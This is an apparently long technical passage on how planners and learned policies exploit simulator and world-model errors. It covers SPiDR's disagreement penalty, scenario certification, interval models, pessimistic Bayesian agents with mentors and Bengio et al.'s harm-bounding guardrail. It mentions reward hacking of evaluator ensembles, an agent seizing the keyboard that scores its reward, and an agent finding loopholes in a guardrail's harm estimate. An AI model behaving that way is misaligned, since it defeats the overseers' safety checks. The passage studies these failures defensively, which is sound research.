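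Another step in the proof is doubtful. A smaller upper bound doesn't by itself imply a smaller gap, so the proof assumes that the best single engine's gap comes arbitrarily close to its bound. Several examples that Bhamidipaty and colleagues computed for a similar bound fell far short of it.

The theorem also describes a blend that can switch engines at every step, whereas PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one engine for a whole episode, so it follows the average rule. An average of the engines' returns can be less accurate than the best engine alone. In the three-plan example, the average prediction for plan B is 5, which is 4 too high, while Model 2 is never off by more than 1.

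Training in several engines may still be worthwhile. The theorem concerns how accurately a blend predicts returns, but protection against exploitation only requires that a trick that works in one engine earn little in the others.

### When the simulators agree and the policy is unsafe

Some robots have to limit a quantity such as collisions, no matter how much reward they could gain by exceeding the limit. Engineers assign this quantity a cost and set a budget d for its discounted total. With domain randomization, they then look for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost over the simulators is at most d.

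*SPiDR* gives an example in which such a policy is unsafe even though every simulator is very close to reality. A robot chooses one of two actions and then ends up permanently in either a busy area or a quiet one. Each step has a reward and a cost of 1 in the busy area, and both are 0 in the quiet area. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost of ending up in the busy area is 9, and the budget is 4.59.

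| Action | Chance of busy area, all simulators | Chance of busy area, reality | Cost in simulation | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 4.59 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.50 | 4.59 |

Action 1 earns more and just meets the budget in simulation, so training selects it, but in reality it exceeds the budget. Action 2 would have been safe. The same happens if the error is any ε up to 1/4 instead of 0.01, but the excess is only 9ε, so a tiny error causes a tiny violation.

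Averaging doesn't cause the failure in this example, because all the simulators have the same probabilities. A worst-case rule over them would also choose action 1.

### A cost for disagreement

SPiDR's remedy starts from a bound with much the same derivation as MOPO's:

C_real(π) ≤ average C_sim(π) + γL × (average discounted sum of D).

Here C is the discounted total cost of policy π, D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L limits how quickly later costs can change between nearby states. In the example, L is 10 and D is 0.01 at the first step, so the last term is 0.09 for either action. With this term added, action 1 comes to 4.68, which is over the budget, and action 2 comes to 4.59, which is just within it. Knowing D exactly would therefore solve the problem.

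As in MOPO, the true error is unknown, so SPiDR estimates D from simulators alone. Each training step has four parts:

1. Simulate the chosen action in the robot's current simulator.
2. Simulate the same action from the same state in n other randomly drawn simulators.
3. Compute v, the variance of those n predicted next states, summed over all components of the state.
4. Record a cost of c + λv instead of the usual c.

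The rest of the training is ordinary domain randomization. In three simulated tasks, eight additional simulators were enough to stay within the budget, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

The safety theorem applies to a cost based on the true distance D. A separate result justifies using v, under stronger assumptions. The state space must be bounded. Reality and every simulator must also be within ε of the average simulator, by a measure that becomes infinite if reality does something the average simulator considers impossible. Finally, the predicted next states must have at least some minimum spread for every state and action. Then, with high probability,

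D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + terms that shrink as n grows,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Even with unlimited simulators, the part proportional to ε remains, and v doesn't measure it.

The assumption of a minimum spread rules out the case where all simulators confidently make the same wrong prediction. *SPiDR* acknowledges that the variance would underestimate the error in that case. In the two-action example, v is above zero only because the next state is random, and it is nearly equal for both actions (0.2499 and 0.25), so the penalty only reduces the budget by a fixed amount. The penalty gives the right answer only if λ is about 0.36, because a smaller value lets the policy choose action 1 some of the time and a larger one rules out both actions.

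### Tests on two real robots

*SPiDR* reports tests on two robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can collide. Each car policy had five trials, and each Go1 policy had ten.

Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both real robots. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits on both. They also earned more reward on the car, because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the target. Rewards on the Go1 were similar. Policies from RAMU, a robust method that trains in only one simulator, followed commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial.

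These results depend on the choice of λ. The recommended procedure is to start on the real robot with the largest plausible value and lower it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first trial is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and simulation alone can't confirm that. Training with a lower budget is simpler and reduced the car's real cost, but the cost still exceeded the limit even with a training budget of zero, which the optimizer failed to find a policy to meet.

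A test with two car simulators is more informative about structural error. The training simulator used a simplified model of the car, and the test simulator added tire forces and detailed motor behavior. Only SPiDR stayed within the safety limit. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make ordinary domain randomization safe.

Disagreement between parameter settings also helps against effects that none of the training simulators include. When a cart had to balance a pole, v was highest for strong pushes and when the pole was nearly upright, where small disturbances have large consequences. Motion that is sensitive to the parameters is probably also sensitive to missing physics, so the penalty leads to gentler behavior in both cases. But if a missing effect matters in a calm situation where every parameter setting predicts the same outcome, the penalty is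 close to zero and does little to steer the policy away from that situation.

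## What a safety check against many models certifies

SPiDR compares simulators during training. Engineers can also compare them after training, by running the finished policy in many randomly drawn simulators and accepting it only if it never fails. What passing this test proves depends on where the simulators came from and whether the policy was trained in them.

### Passing 300 tests

Suppose a plan fails in a fraction p of the models in some distribution. The chance that it passes N independent draws is

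(1 − p)^N.

With p = 1% and N = 300, this is about 4.9%, and a plan that fails more often is even less likely to pass. Passing all 300 draws therefore gives about 95% confidence that the plan fails in at most 1% of the models. At this confidence, the bound is roughly 3/N, so certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about three million draws. The calculation is the same however complicated the plan and the simulators are.

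The 1% applies only to the distribution of models. A robot using the fast gait from the earlier friction example would pass all 300 tests with friction drawn from 0.45 to 0.55 and still fall on a real floor with friction 0.3. More draws from the same range wouldn't reveal the problem. Even if the range includes the real friction, the real system may be among the 1% of cases where the robot fails. The 1% is a probability of real failure only if the real system is itself like a random draw from the distribution, as it might be for a factory whose robots differ slightly in mass.

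Tests in the real world have a similar limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions, since other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. ("Probably" is weak here. A car with exactly that failure rate would have a clean record 37% of the time.)

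### Testing on the draws used for training

The formula assumes that the engineer fixed the plan before drawing the models. If an optimizer chose the plan because it did well on those 300 draws, the 95% figure is wrong.

Suppose the optimizer compares 1,000 plans, each of which fails in 2% of the models, and the plans fail independently of one another. Any one plan has a 0.23% chance of passing all 300 draws, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is about 90%. The optimizer then picks a plan whose clean record is mostly luck, which is the same optimizer's curse that arises with a single simulator.

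The simplest remedy is to test the finished plan on fresh draws. If an engineer adjusts the plan after each failure and tests it again on the same draws, those draws become training data. Using new draws for every attempt is better, but with repeated attempts a flawed plan can still pass by chance. If ten successive versions of a plan each fail in 1% of the models, the chance that at least one passes its own 300 draws is about 40%.

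The other remedy keeps the training draws and corrects the formula. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, consider a planner who adjusts d numbers to minimize a cost, subject to one constraint from each of N random draws. Let V be the probability that the solution violates the constraint from a new draw. Then

probability that V > ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1,

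where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws from N. The right-hand side is the chance of fewer than d failures in N tests that each fail with probability ε. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the figure for a fixed plan.

The bound depends on d because at most d of the draws determine the solution. Removing any other draw leaves the solution unchanged, so the remaining draws serve almost as fresh tests of that solution.

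In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the planner fits the narrowest straight strip that contains 1,650 randomly drawn points, adjusting three numbers (slope, height and width). The planner can then be about 99.999% confident that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution the points came from. The same guarantee takes 2,942 draws with ten adjustable numbers and 1,146 for a fixed plan, which has none. With 300 draws, the confidence is 95% for a fixed plan, 58% with three adjustable numbers and about 0.1% with ten.

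The theorem requires convexity, meaning that if two plans satisfy the constraint from a draw, every weighted average of them must too. (It also assumes that the sampled problem has a unique solution, but Campi and Garatti show how to relax this.) Robot control often violates convexity. For example, a robot can pass a pillar on the left or right, but the average of the two routes hits the pillar. Neural network policies are not convex either, and they have far too many parameters. Even if the theorem applied to the fireball controller, which has 1,088 parameters, the guarantee would require more than 100,000 draws for ε = 1%.

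Later results do not require convexity. They measure how many draws the solution depends on after the planner has found it, an approach called wait-and-judge. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents software for convex scenario problems, describes this as a major turning point in the theory. However, the measurement can take a lot of computing time. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), a draw can matter in a non-convex problem even if the solution satisfies its constraint with room to spare. The planner may therefore have to remove the draws one at a time and solve the problem again each time. One training run for Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm took about 8 hours, so 300 repetitions would take about 100 days. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) uses fresh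 draws instead. For a trained policy, this nearly always takes less computing time.

### Checking every model in a set

A plan that passes a check on sampled models may still fail in a small share of the full set. Some methods rule this out by covering the whole set at once. The most common kind of set is an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition probability a lower and upper limit instead of one value.

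Suppose a robot tries to cross a ledge. On each attempt it reaches the other side, stays where it is or falls, with these limits:

| Outcome of one attempt | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Stays where it is | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Falls | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The probabilities must sum to 1, so the adversary can't lower the chance of success all the way to 0.50. The robot keeps trying until it crosses or falls, and in the worst case it eventually falls with probability 0.03/(0.03 + 0.57), or 5%. This 5% limit holds for every model in the set, including models that random draws would almost never produce.

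Each state and action has its own limits, so the set is rectangular and the robust algorithms described earlier apply. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that two standard verification programs, PRISM and Storm, already implement these algorithms. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so an engineer first divides them into a finite number of cells. Each interval must hold for every point in its cell. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes such intervals as particularly useful when data give bounds on the probabilities but not exact values. If those bounds are wrong, the guarantee may not hold.

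The main practical limit is the number of states. An arm with six joints has 10¹² states if each joint's position and speed are divided into ten cells. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that standard requirements, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.95, can be checked in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. But finding a randomized strategy that meets several objectives in every model of the set is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder.

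*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simplified, verifiable version of it together, with a measured error between the two. The paper cites research that achieves parts of this, but the combined system is still a proposal.

### Planning for the worst of the most probable models

In the methods above, an engineer chooses the set. A Bayesian posterior can choose it instead. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this idea to define an idealized agent with access to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each time step the agent does the following:

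1. Update the probability of every world model on a list, which may be infinite.
2. Take the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case return over those models.
4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and calculate what the mentor would earn.
5. Let the mentor choose the next action if that return exceeds the worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

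Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that recognizing E doesn't take too much computation. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model.

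The proof uses a second world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c_E. If β is high enough, the second model is always among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to define E or even to have thought of it.

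The value of β has to be very high. With w = 0.001 and c_E = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

The theorem also assumes that the true world model is on the list with positive prior probability. Cohen and Hutter answer the objection that nobody could write such a list by saying it could contain every computable world model, which would make the assumption innocuous. No computer could carry out the calculation with that list. They hope practical approximations will keep the safety property, but they don't prove that any do.

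They also address the worry that w would be tiny on so long a list. If the mentor chooses all the actions at first, the observations raise the probability of the true model, and the agent can start with that higher w. Raising w to 0.5 in the example lowers the required β to 0.99995. But the mentor's actions can't raise c_E unless E happens, because the two models make the same predictions until then. β would still have to be very close to 1 for an event that takes a complicated rule to describe.

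In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) questions how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah comments there that such an agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. This doesn't contradict the proof that requests for help die out, because the proof gives no limit on how long that takes.

The same rule can protect against a wrong reward function. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that its reward measures its operators' satisfaction and that it measures the keys pressed on a certain computer. Seizing the keyboard scores well only under the second hypothesis. If β is high enough to keep both hypotheses in the set, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case return because it scores poorly under the first.

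### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to single actions. A separate program, called a guardrail, estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. They call each candidate world model a theory.

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm always predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true one. The result doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent whose behavior changes as it learns violates the independence assumption.

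The second result drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total down to this rank | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 8% | 50% |
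| 4 | 0.02 | 2% | 0% |

With α = 10%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and estimates the harm at 2%. With α = 5%, it also keeps the third, and the estimate rises to 50%. Averaging over all the theories would give about 5%, which is far too low if the third theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time step.

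The experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that were either present or absent, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories. For δ = 5%, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

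The experiment also shows how small risks accumulate. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action. An agent that takes that risk 25 times in a row has a 93% chance of an explosion.

In the slot machine example, the list of theories included the true one by design. A complete, exactly correct theory of the real world may be too large to write down, let alone use in a calculation. Bengio and colleagues partly accept this objection, and list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial theories, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly. They also note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior for independent observations concentrates on the theories closest to it. That doesn't restore the harm bound, because a theory can predict ordinary observations best and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

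Other open problems would remain even if the list included the true theory. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so the guardrail may stay overcautious. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the bound, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimate. An agent that used such loopholes would be exploiting the guardrail in the same way that an agent can exploit a simulator.

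### World models that state their own uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader program called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier is a program that proves that the AI's actions lead only to acceptable outcomes in the world model, or bounds the probability that they don't. The world model may be a single model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over models. Because people's behavior is hard to predict, they suggest listing possible human behaviors and proving safety for each.

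"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Testing with domain randomization is only Level 3. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it hasn't yet covered. A clean record over 300 draws gives a statistical bound on the failure rate, but only for the distribution the draws came from.

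If the check uses a distribution of world models, the counterpart of Cohen and Hutter's assumption is that the truth has positive probability. If it uses a set, the world model has to allow every future effect that matters for safety. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. Jobst Heitzig raised a basic form of this objection in a mailing-list discussion, *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), arguing that proofs apply only to formal models and all models are somewhat wrong, so it is unclear what the guarantee covers.

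Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε.

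Second, they argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people examine them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, though they could still be false.

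Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the real value is 20 or 45. One commenter finds it laughable to claim that such cautious models can be both correct and informative, and asks for a demonstration. Another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Their objection is hard to dismiss for open-ended tasks, because a model that allows almost any outcome can't be used to certify a useful plan. Ammann's approach is more plausible for a robot in a closed workspace, where engineers can measure most of what matters.

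Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for observations that contradict the world model while the AI is running, and switching to a trustworthy backup system if any appear. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and this monitoring tests whether it is. That answers the commenter who wants a demonstration, who argues that anyone who believed in the guarantee would consider such monitoring pointless. Monitoring can still catch an error too late, if the first sign of it is the accident itself.

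## Why an error shared by every model stays exploitable

Checking a plan in several models works when at least one of them lacks the error that makes the plan look good. Suppose we add a fourth plan, D, which takes a shortcut across a wet floor. Engineers trained all three models on recordings from dry floors, so each model predicts a return of 10. The real robot slips and earns 0.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Choice |
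|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all members | 6 | 5 | 7.3 | 10 | D |
| Worst member | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 | D |
| Average of the two worst members | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10 | D |
| Average minus 1 × standard deviation | 6 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 10 | D |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2 | D |
| Model 1 alone | 6 | 12 | 9 | 10 | B |
| True return | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | |

All five rules that use the whole ensemble choose D. Model 1 alone would have led to B, which earns 1, so the ensemble does slightly worse here than its least accurate member. Without D on the list, the same five rules chose A or C and earned 6 or 7.

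A larger disagreement penalty wouldn't help, because the predictions for D have a standard deviation of 0. Adding more networks trained on dry floors wouldn't help either. Adding one model that was exactly right about all four plans would stop most of the rules from choosing D. The worst-case rule and the penalized average would then choose A, the regret rule would choose C, and the average of the two worst members would rate A and C equally. But the plain average would still choose D, by 7.5 to 7.25, because the three wrong predictions would outweigh the correct one.

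Plan D doesn't contradict the guarantees in earlier sections, because they all assume some form of coverage. D's true return is below every prediction, so D doesn't meet even the bracketing condition.

### Two parts of a model's error

The error of member j for plan π is its predicted return minus the true return. It has two parts:

e_j(π) = J_j(π) − J_real(π) = c(π) + u_j(π).

The shared error c(π) is the average error of all the models that the same data and training method could produce. The rest of member j's error, u_j(π), is specific to that member. For plan D, the shared error is 10. For plan B, Model 1 is off by 11 and the other two by 0 and 1, so most of Model 1's error seems to be specific to it.

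Averaging the predictions averages out the u_j but leaves c unchanged. Taking the lowest prediction doesn't remove c either, since the error of the lowest prediction is c plus the lowest u_j.

A shared error affects the choice only if it differs between plans. If every model overrated every plan by the same amount, the ranking would still be right. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found a similar effect with six language models that imitated survey respondents in 12 countries. Disagreement among the models identified wrong estimates of the difference between two countries better than wrong estimates for one country (0.87 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An error that is the same for both countries cancels in the difference, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the remaining error.

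To see how much error is left after averaging, treat the errors as random across plans. Suppose each member's error has mean 0 and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the average of J errors contains J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, all divided by J²:

variance of the average error = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The effective number of members is

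J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many models with uncorrelated errors would give an equally accurate average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, take this formula from survey statistics, where it measures how much less a sample reveals when people in the same group give similar answers. The table sets σ² to 1.

| Members | Variance, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Variance, ρ = 0.9 |
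|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 1.90 | 0.905 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.90 |

When the errors of ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.67 members with uncorrelated errors. Adding more members never raises that equivalent above two. Even with unlimited members, the variance of the shared error remains.

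The correlation ρ is an average over plans, so it may not describe the plan that an optimizer finds. The members' errors could be unrelated on 999 plans and identical on the thousandth, and ρ would still be low. Afrin and Shihab also warn that covariance alone gives no guarantee about extreme cases.

### What disagreement leaves out

Under the same assumptions, the average squared spread of the members' predictions around their mean is

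σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

This depends only on the member-specific errors. With five members, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.4, and the variance of the average error is 0.6. The two always add up to σ². If ρ rises to 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 while the variance of the average error rises to 0.92. Low disagreement can therefore mean that the members are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. (The formula leaves out constant offsets. If one member rates every plan 2 points too high, disagreement rises but the average still ranks the plans in the same order.)

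Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the problem in a small test with an ensemble trained to fit a curve that bends sharply on one side. All the networks smoothed over the bends, so they made the same error and disagreed little there. They also predicted too much random noise in that region, because training treated their misfit as noise. MOPO's penalty uses the predicted standard deviation, so it may respond to some shared errors that disagreement misses. But it can do so only where the recordings reveal the misfit, and there are no recordings of the wet floor.

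No better statistic can solve this. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone can't identify the shared error, and the proof takes only a few lines. Choose any function h of the plan. Add h(π) to the true return of every plan and subtract it from every member's error:

J_j(π) = [J_real(π) + h(π)] + [e_j(π) − h(π)].

In the example, all three models predict 10 for plan D, whether the plan is worth 10 and they are all right or it is worth 0 and they are all wrong. Anything computed from the predictions alone therefore has the same value in both cases.

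Recordings of the real system limit how wrong the models can be about the situations recorded. Elsewhere, finding the shared error takes new evidence or an added assumption, which physics can supply. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) checked whether the joint angles in a simulated walk changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. A simulator that fails this check must be wrong somewhere. The check ranked some groups of simulators well but didn't work as an alarm during a run. A simulator can also pass it while being wrong about friction.

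Disagreement can still track error well in familiar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.68 for behavior that solves the task, but 0.03 for random behavior.

### How the exploited error grows with search

Suppose a search draws K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the score of the chosen candidate exceeds its true value by at most

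√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v is the variance of the average error, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The chosen candidate's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, so the proof only has to bound that. For any positive number t, the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and the best choice of t gives the formula.

The next table gives the bound with σ² = 1, for a single model and for ensembles with different correlations.

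| Candidates | One model | Five members, ρ = 0.5 | Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | Five members, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.32 | 3.03 | 1.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.07 | 3.72 | 2.35 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates searched, but the benefit of adding correlated members also grows slowly. With ρ = 0.5, an unlimited ensemble searched over 10,000 candidates has the same bound as a single model searched over 100. A larger search can therefore cancel the entire benefit of averaging.

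The candidate with the highest score may not be the best one. It scored at least as high as the best candidate, so the value lost by choosing it can't exceed the difference between their errors. With K candidates, the average loss is at most 2√(2v log K), which is 4.70 for 100 candidates and 6.65 for 10,000 when v is 0.6.

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The errors average zero over the candidates, apart from a constant offset. An offset makes all the scores too high or too low but doesn't change the choice.
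- Large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. The errors of different candidates don't have to be independent.
- The candidates come from a distribution fixed in advance. If the search adapts, the limit on large errors has to hold for each new candidate, given everything the search has seen so far.

The slow growth depends most on the second assumption. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) derives the worst case when only the standard deviation of the errors over the candidates is known. The overrating can then grow with the square root of K rather than the square root of log K, so the best-scoring of 256 plans can be overrated by about 16 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 under the normal-like assumption.

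In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compare the effects of common and rare extreme errors in the reward models used to train language models. They assume the error is independent of the true value. If extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values, raising the score required for acceptance eventually selects for error alone, and the accepted candidates are no better on average than unselected ones. If extreme errors are very rare, the true value keeps rising with the score. The reward models they tested seemed closer to the second case.

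Simulators may well be closer to the first case. The PhysX error that threw the can out of the basket was far outside the range of ordinary prediction errors. Suppose one plan in 10,000 triggers a glitch that adds 1,000 to the predicted return. A search over 100 random plans finds such a plan about 1% of the time, and a search over 100,000 almost always finds one.

### From scoring text to simulating plans

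Afrin and Shihab study ensembles of language models or reward models that grade each response to a prompt, and a search that keeps the response with the highest average grade. Their formulas for variance and disagreement, and their proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error, apply to any set of numerical scores, including simulated returns. The search bound also applies if a planner scores a fixed list of plans by their average return across the ensemble. The bound on overrating holds for the worst-case score too, because the lowest prediction is never above the average.

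The bound is harder to apply to policy training. Each update uses the models' predictions to decide what to try next, which steers the search toward plans that the models overrate. The bound that held for the errors of the first plans may therefore not hold for later ones.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same √(log K) growth rate for planners that use learned video-like models, where K is the number of action sequences scored. Their planner scores 9,000 sequences to produce one plan. Because it adapts its samples as it goes, they treat the formula as a prediction rather than a guarantee. They tested it by quadrupling the number of sequences, which raises √(log K) by only about 7%.

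On a block-pushing task where the model was fairly accurate, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On a set of robot-arm tasks where the model often scored plans incorrectly, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 cases, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second model, successes on the same arm tasks rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

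The arm tasks also show how search exploits a flawed score. Jia and colleagues compared pairs of successful and failed plans for the same task. The score ranked 98% of pairs correctly when computed from the real outcome, but only 25% when computed from the predicted outcome, which is worse than chance. This would be expected if the planner had picked many of the failed plans because the model overrated them. Each planner used a single model, so the test doesn't show how often an ensemble would share the error.

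### Reversed rankings in an ensemble

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a single imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, apart from trivial cases. It doesn't cover scores that combine several models. The extension below is an inference from its proof and applies to a finite ensemble with finitely many states and actions.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that picking a new random ensemble member at every simulation step amounts to using one averaged model, so the theorem applies directly in that case.

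If each run uses the same member throughout, the score is the average of the members' returns, which may not match the return in any single model. The first half of the proof still works, because if a small change to a policy raises the average score and lowers the true return, the original and changed policies form a reversed pair.

Suppose no such change exists anywhere. The proof then needs a path between any two policies with the same true return, along which every policy has that return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such a path exists for a single model, and this applies here because reality is a single model, even though the average isn't. The average score can't change along the path, so policies with equal true returns have equal average scores. When true returns differ, the average score can only rise with the true return, so the average would rank all policies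 exactly as reality does. An average that neither matches reality's ranking nor scores all policies equally must therefore rank some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality.

The member that gives the lowest return, and so sets the worst-case score, can differ between policies. But with finitely many members, any region of policies contains a smaller region where the same member is always lowest, so the worst-case score there is that member's return. The theorem holds in any such region, however small. The region therefore contains two policies that the score ranks in the wrong order, unless that member scores all policies there equally or ranks them all correctly. Including an exact model of reality in the ensemble doesn't prevent this, because a different member can give the lowest return elsewhere.

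These reversals aren't necessarily dangerous. The worst-case rule scores plan A above plan C even though C earns more, but A still earns the 6 points the rule predicted. With coverage, a reversal can make the rule too cautious, but it can't make the rule score a plan higher than what the plan earns. Plan D lacks this protection, and choosing it over C earns 7 fewer points.

The extension also doesn't show how large the reversals are. The safe-horizon formula still applies to the averaged model, with δ as the largest difference between its probabilities and the real ones. Averaging can cancel the errors of two members that are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, but if both are off by 0.01 in the same direction, δ stays at 0.01 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is still 11 steps.

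### Rarer errors, real trials and weaker searches

One reply is that shared errors are rarer than errors in a single model, so an optimizer is less likely to find them. Suppose each of five models badly overrates 1% of plans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overrate a given plan is one in 10 billion. If a tenth of each model's mistakes have a common cause and fall on the same plans, the chance is about one in 1,000.

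In the second case, a search over 100 random plans has a 63% chance of including a plan that a given model overrates, but only about a 10% chance of including one that all five overrate. With 10,000 plans, both outcomes are nearly certain. The ensemble therefore protects well only when the search is short. Policy training isn't a random search, so it could find a shared error sooner if the predicted return rises steadily toward it, or miss the error if the models disagree about everything nearby.

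Evidence from outside the models is a stronger defense. One real attempt at plan D would reveal an error of 10, and the models could then learn from the result. ME-TRPO runs real trials and retrains its models on the results in every cycle. This works only if the trials are affordable and the robot can survive a fall.

Evidence from similar situations can also help if the shared error is similar there. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to estimate how far the language models were off on each question, then subtracted that error from the predictions for five other countries. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement among the models didn't change, because the correction moved all their answers by the same amount. Corrections taken from unrelated questions raised the average error to 0.246. By the same logic, we couldn't learn how the robot slips on wet floors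 from measurements on dry ones.

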